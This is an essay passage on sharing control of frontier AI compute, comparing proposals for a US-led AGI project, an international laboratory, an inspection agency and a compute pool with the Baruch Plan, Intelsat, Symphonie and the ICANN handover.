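The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. America would destroy its bombs only once the authority was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then settle how to check compliance. A UN commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

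Either sequence would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped work on a bomb and admitted foreign inspectors while America still had its weapons. American officials had noted that a breakdown during the transition would leave their country in a favourable position. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have given up its main advantage over the larger Soviet army before anyone could verify that others had complied.

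Baruch's attack on the veto gave Soviet diplomats an easy objection, but better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

A compute treaty between Washington and Beijing would be hard to agree on because China is far behind in compute. A freeze would preserve the American lead, and the United States would be reluctant to give up that lead before a freeze.

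### How Intelsat divided power

The United States accepted limits on its control of communications satellites even though it could have built a global system alone. In August 1964 it agreed with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia to set up Intelsat, which would own the system jointly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the rules in detail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work as well as people.)

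Members invested money, earned returns and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private American company created under an act of Congress, managed the satellites.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the extra votes needed for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, fell to 8.5%. The three non-European partners and the United States could then approve these decisions themselves, so Europe could delay a launch but could not block it permanently unless one of the three also opposed it.

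Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or accept ground stations. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. American negotiators expected their technical lead to shrink, so they took control of the early decisions and promised to renegotiate later. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition.

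Intelsat's members shared votes, but US companies received most of the work on its first four generations of satellites. Companies outside the United States received nothing from the contracts for the first satellite, 3% for the second generation, 6% for the third and 28–37% for the fourth, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970).

### American conditions on a European satellite

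France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. They wanted a stronger European space industry and more of Intelsat's contracts. American officials worried that a government-subsidized regional system would take customers from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs.

Europe had no rocket ready to launch the satellites. When the Symphonie team asked NASA in 1968, it offered to launch them for a fee if they were experimental and any later commercial service followed Intelsat's rules. The Europeans took this as a refusal to launch a commercial system. In 1971, Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that they would not give up their own rocket programme without a guarantee that America would launch their regional satellites.

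In October 1970, European negotiators understood that the United States would launch a European regional satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members opposed it. Four months later, the United States required two-thirds to support it. If all 77 members had voted, the satellite would have needed 26 votes under the first rule and 52 under the second.

After Europe's own rocket failed, France and West Germany accepted the experimental label in 1974, and American rockets launched both satellites. By then European governments had decided to build a new rocket, Ariane, which later won most of the commercial launch market. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* credits the American restriction with helping to bring Ariane about. Airbus has an interest in that account, and France had other reasons for wanting independence from American technology. But the dispute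 gave European governments a concrete example of how dependence could harm them.

America gave up votes inside Intelsat but still controlled the rockets that any competitor needed. A joint AI project could have the same weakness. A partner with a large share of the votes would still depend on Washington if it needed an American export licence to replace its chips.

### Letting go of internet names

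Until 2016 the US government oversaw the top level of the internet's naming system, which lets computers find the address behind a name such as example.org. ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, managed this level under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The company Verisign needed the NTIA's permission to change the central file that lists top-level domains such as .com and .fr. The Congressional Research Service (2015) observed that the contract arguably gave the US government more influence than any other government had.

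In March 2014 the NTIA asked ICANN to plan a handover. The plan had to keep the system secure and open, satisfy its users and have broad support. The agency would not accept a replacement run by governments, which ruled out a transfer to the United Nations.

Congress used a spending law to forbid the handover during the 2016 financial year. The contract expired at the end of that year, and on 20 October the agency stopped requiring Verisign to get permission. The companies, engineers and other users who had designed the new arrangements now oversee ICANN through its bylaws and contracts. Thomas Rickert, a lawyer who helped lead the work on accountability, called one provision an "eternity clause" because it gave this community lasting power, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (2016).

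The United States gave up a real power but lost little by doing so. For 18 years it had described its role as temporary, and no rival government took over. Domain names are also much easier to share than chips. Adding a country's domain to the central file takes nothing from other countries, whereas a chip that is training a model in Brazil cannot train one in Texas at the same time.

### An Intelsat for AGI

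In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill bases a detailed proposal on the satellite precedent. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain.

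The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether a country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

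That second condition matters because the United States could end up with just over two-thirds of the vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. Only the other founders could then stop it, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the rule that requires their agreement. The treaty would need to include that rule or fix the American vote at 52%.

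Poorer countries would have little say. If every country qualified for the free shares, India would receive about 0.9% of the total, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed would take about five months to reach that limit. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models and give them much more compute than they would otherwise have. Members could buy frontier chips, and non-members in good standing could pay to use approved models. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

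MacAskill wants a monopoly because a developer without close rivals could pause without losing its lead when a model looked dangerous. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be less likely than a single government to use its AI to establish a dictatorship. But he worries about bureaucracy and about putting so much power in one project.

### A laboratory, an inspectorate or a pool

Most earlier proposals for joint AI development took the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. At CERN, richer members pay more but each country has one vote. An AI laboratory run this way could give scientists from small countries a fairer hearing than Intelsat did. But the United States would have little reason to contribute its best technology, since countries with hardly any chips could outvote it.

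Size is another difficulty. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s would have had about 0.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone was using 17 times as much. The laboratory could still do valuable research on medicine or safety, but its members would continue to depend on the largest companies.

An inspection agency would leave chips with their current owners and check how those owners use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for nuclear material. The advisers of 1946 distrusted this approach because they expected inspectors to struggle to judge intent, keep up with the technology and avoid friction with their hosts. All three objections apply to AI. Intent is hard to judge, for example, because the same chips can train a translation model or a hacking tool.

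Inspectors could avoid some of the guesswork by measuring how much computing a site does, whatever its purpose. The largest sites are easy to find, but occasional visits would not be enough, because a company could do a lot of computing between them. If OpenAI could combine all the compute it had at the end of 2025, it could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in just over a week. An agency would need meters that record continuously, and companies would want proof that the meters did not reveal their trade secrets.

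A pool for poorer countries has a more modest purpose. An advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended a global AI fund in 2024, partly to help countries that cannot afford compute. Renting 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 171,000 H100-equivalents, would cost such a fund about $3 billion a year at $2 an hour each. If the fund divided this compute equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about 1,300 H100-equivalents, a little over half of what South Korea promised a single team in its national contest. Countries could do more by combining their shares to build a regional language model than by each trying to build its own.

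| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Who votes | Who can cut off access | If the host defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project | The project | Member countries, by shareholding | Members by vote, or founders with a kill switch | Other founders try to disable the machines |
| International laboratory | Member governments jointly | Each member equally, if it follows CERN | The laboratory's council, the host or the chip supplier's government | Members lose that site |
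| Inspection agency | Existing owners | Member governments | National governments, acting on its reports | Inspectors raise the alarm |
| Pool for poorer countries | Cloud companies, or the fund itself | Donors and recipients, in agreed shares | The fund, its suppliers or their governments | Users move to another host, if there is one |

### When the host takes the machines

A host government has police, soldiers and control of the electricity supply, so voting rules alone cannot stop it from seizing a data centre. MacAskill proposes placing half of his project's compute outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt each model and split it among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree before it could be reassembled.

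These measures would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre needs a working copy to run it. A well-prepared host might also disconnect the kill switches before anyone used them. MacAskill proposes dividing the models only "if technically feasible". The atomic planners had a similar hope. They expected to "denature" nuclear fuel so that governments could use it for power but not easily for bombs. Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that this worked.

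Even imperfect switches would make seizure riskier, since the host might end up with disabled machines and lose its supply of Dutch lithography equipment and Korean memory. This deterrent is much weaker once the host has enough chips, or a model so capable that it no longer needs its partners. The other founders would have to act before then, on evidence the host would probably dispute.

Inspection gives less protection against seizure, because national governments or private owners already hold the machines. North Korea expelled the atomic agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Other governments had warning but could not agree on how to stop it. A compute agency's warning would be useful only if its members had decided beforehand how to respond, such as by refusing to sell the offender more chips.

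### Speed, secrecy and advantage

Critics of joint projects expect governments to argue while companies move ahead. The Symphonie satellite project supports their view. France and West Germany took 16 months to choose a main contractor, and their promise to divide the work equally caused further delays. Intelsat was much faster, partly because it started with a small group and postponed the hardest questions. Its members signed their first agreement two years after the US Congress authorised the system, and they had worldwide coverage five years after that.

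Two years is still a long time in AI, since at the recent pace quarterly sales of computing power would grow more than sixfold. An interim agreement among a few countries is therefore more practical than a worldwide treaty, though it excludes most of the world when the founding members decide who gets what.

Adding partners also increases the number of people who could leak or steal a model. Limiting full access to a few trusted governments would reduce this risk, but it would make the project less international. Even Intelsat had trouble obtaining technical information from American military satellite programmes because of export controls.

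The American government's strongest reason to refuse is that it would lose part of its advantage. MacAskill replies that it would still control most decisions while sharing the cost and securing scarce equipment from its allies. The allies have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, because America can't make the best AI chips without them. But American negotiators accepted limits on Intelsat partly because they expected their lead to shrink. Officials who believe that AI will soon make their lead permanent would have little reason to accept similar limits.

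### Several suppliers instead of one custodian

Another way to protect users is to make sure they can switch suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20% chance of refusing a customer in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the refusals instead come from a government that all three obey, the chance is still 20%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete on price, but the US government can order all three to stop serving the same customer.

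Competition helped Intelsat's users. From the 1970s it competed with domestic and regional satellites, and later with fibre-optic cables. This forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against charging different prices extended the cuts to poorer countries, where it had less competition. But rich countries also had less need of Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001. A market may protect customers whom several suppliers want to serve but leave nobody obliged to serve remote or poor ones.

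*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies and reduce the risk of expropriation. This is easier to arrange than an international project, and it would spread the profits more widely. But owning shares would not guarantee access to a company's models. A Canadian who owned shares in Anthropic in June 2026 would still have lost access to Fable 5 when the US government restricted it.

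A competitor in another jurisdiction that can make its own chips does the most to protect access. It also makes a dangerous model hardest to restrain, because a developer that pauses may fall behind. MacAskill accepts a monopoly for the sake of restraint. People who fear exclusion more than a race have good reason to prefer several suppliers. A government could support both access and restraint by keeping ordinary computing competitive and applying joint controls only to the largest training runs.

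### Where governments stood in late 2026

None of these plans for shared control was close to adoption. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI research and a global dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern AI. The dialogue's first meetings were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue may help smaller countries argue for access to computing power, but neither can supply chips or overrule a refusal to supply them. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has so far promised its members training rather than computing power.

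In July 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, to set standards for regulating AI, according to Axios. Common standards could make it harder for a government to invent a safety objection to a foreign company. They could also favour the American developers that helped write them, and would not change who owns the chips.

President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, The Star reported on 2 October in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His position makes an agreement like the Baruch Plan very unlikely for now. An American project with allies would not need China's consent, but the US government has not moved towards one either. Its November chip rule favours American companies over companies from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, three countries that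 would be founding partners in MacAskill's plan.
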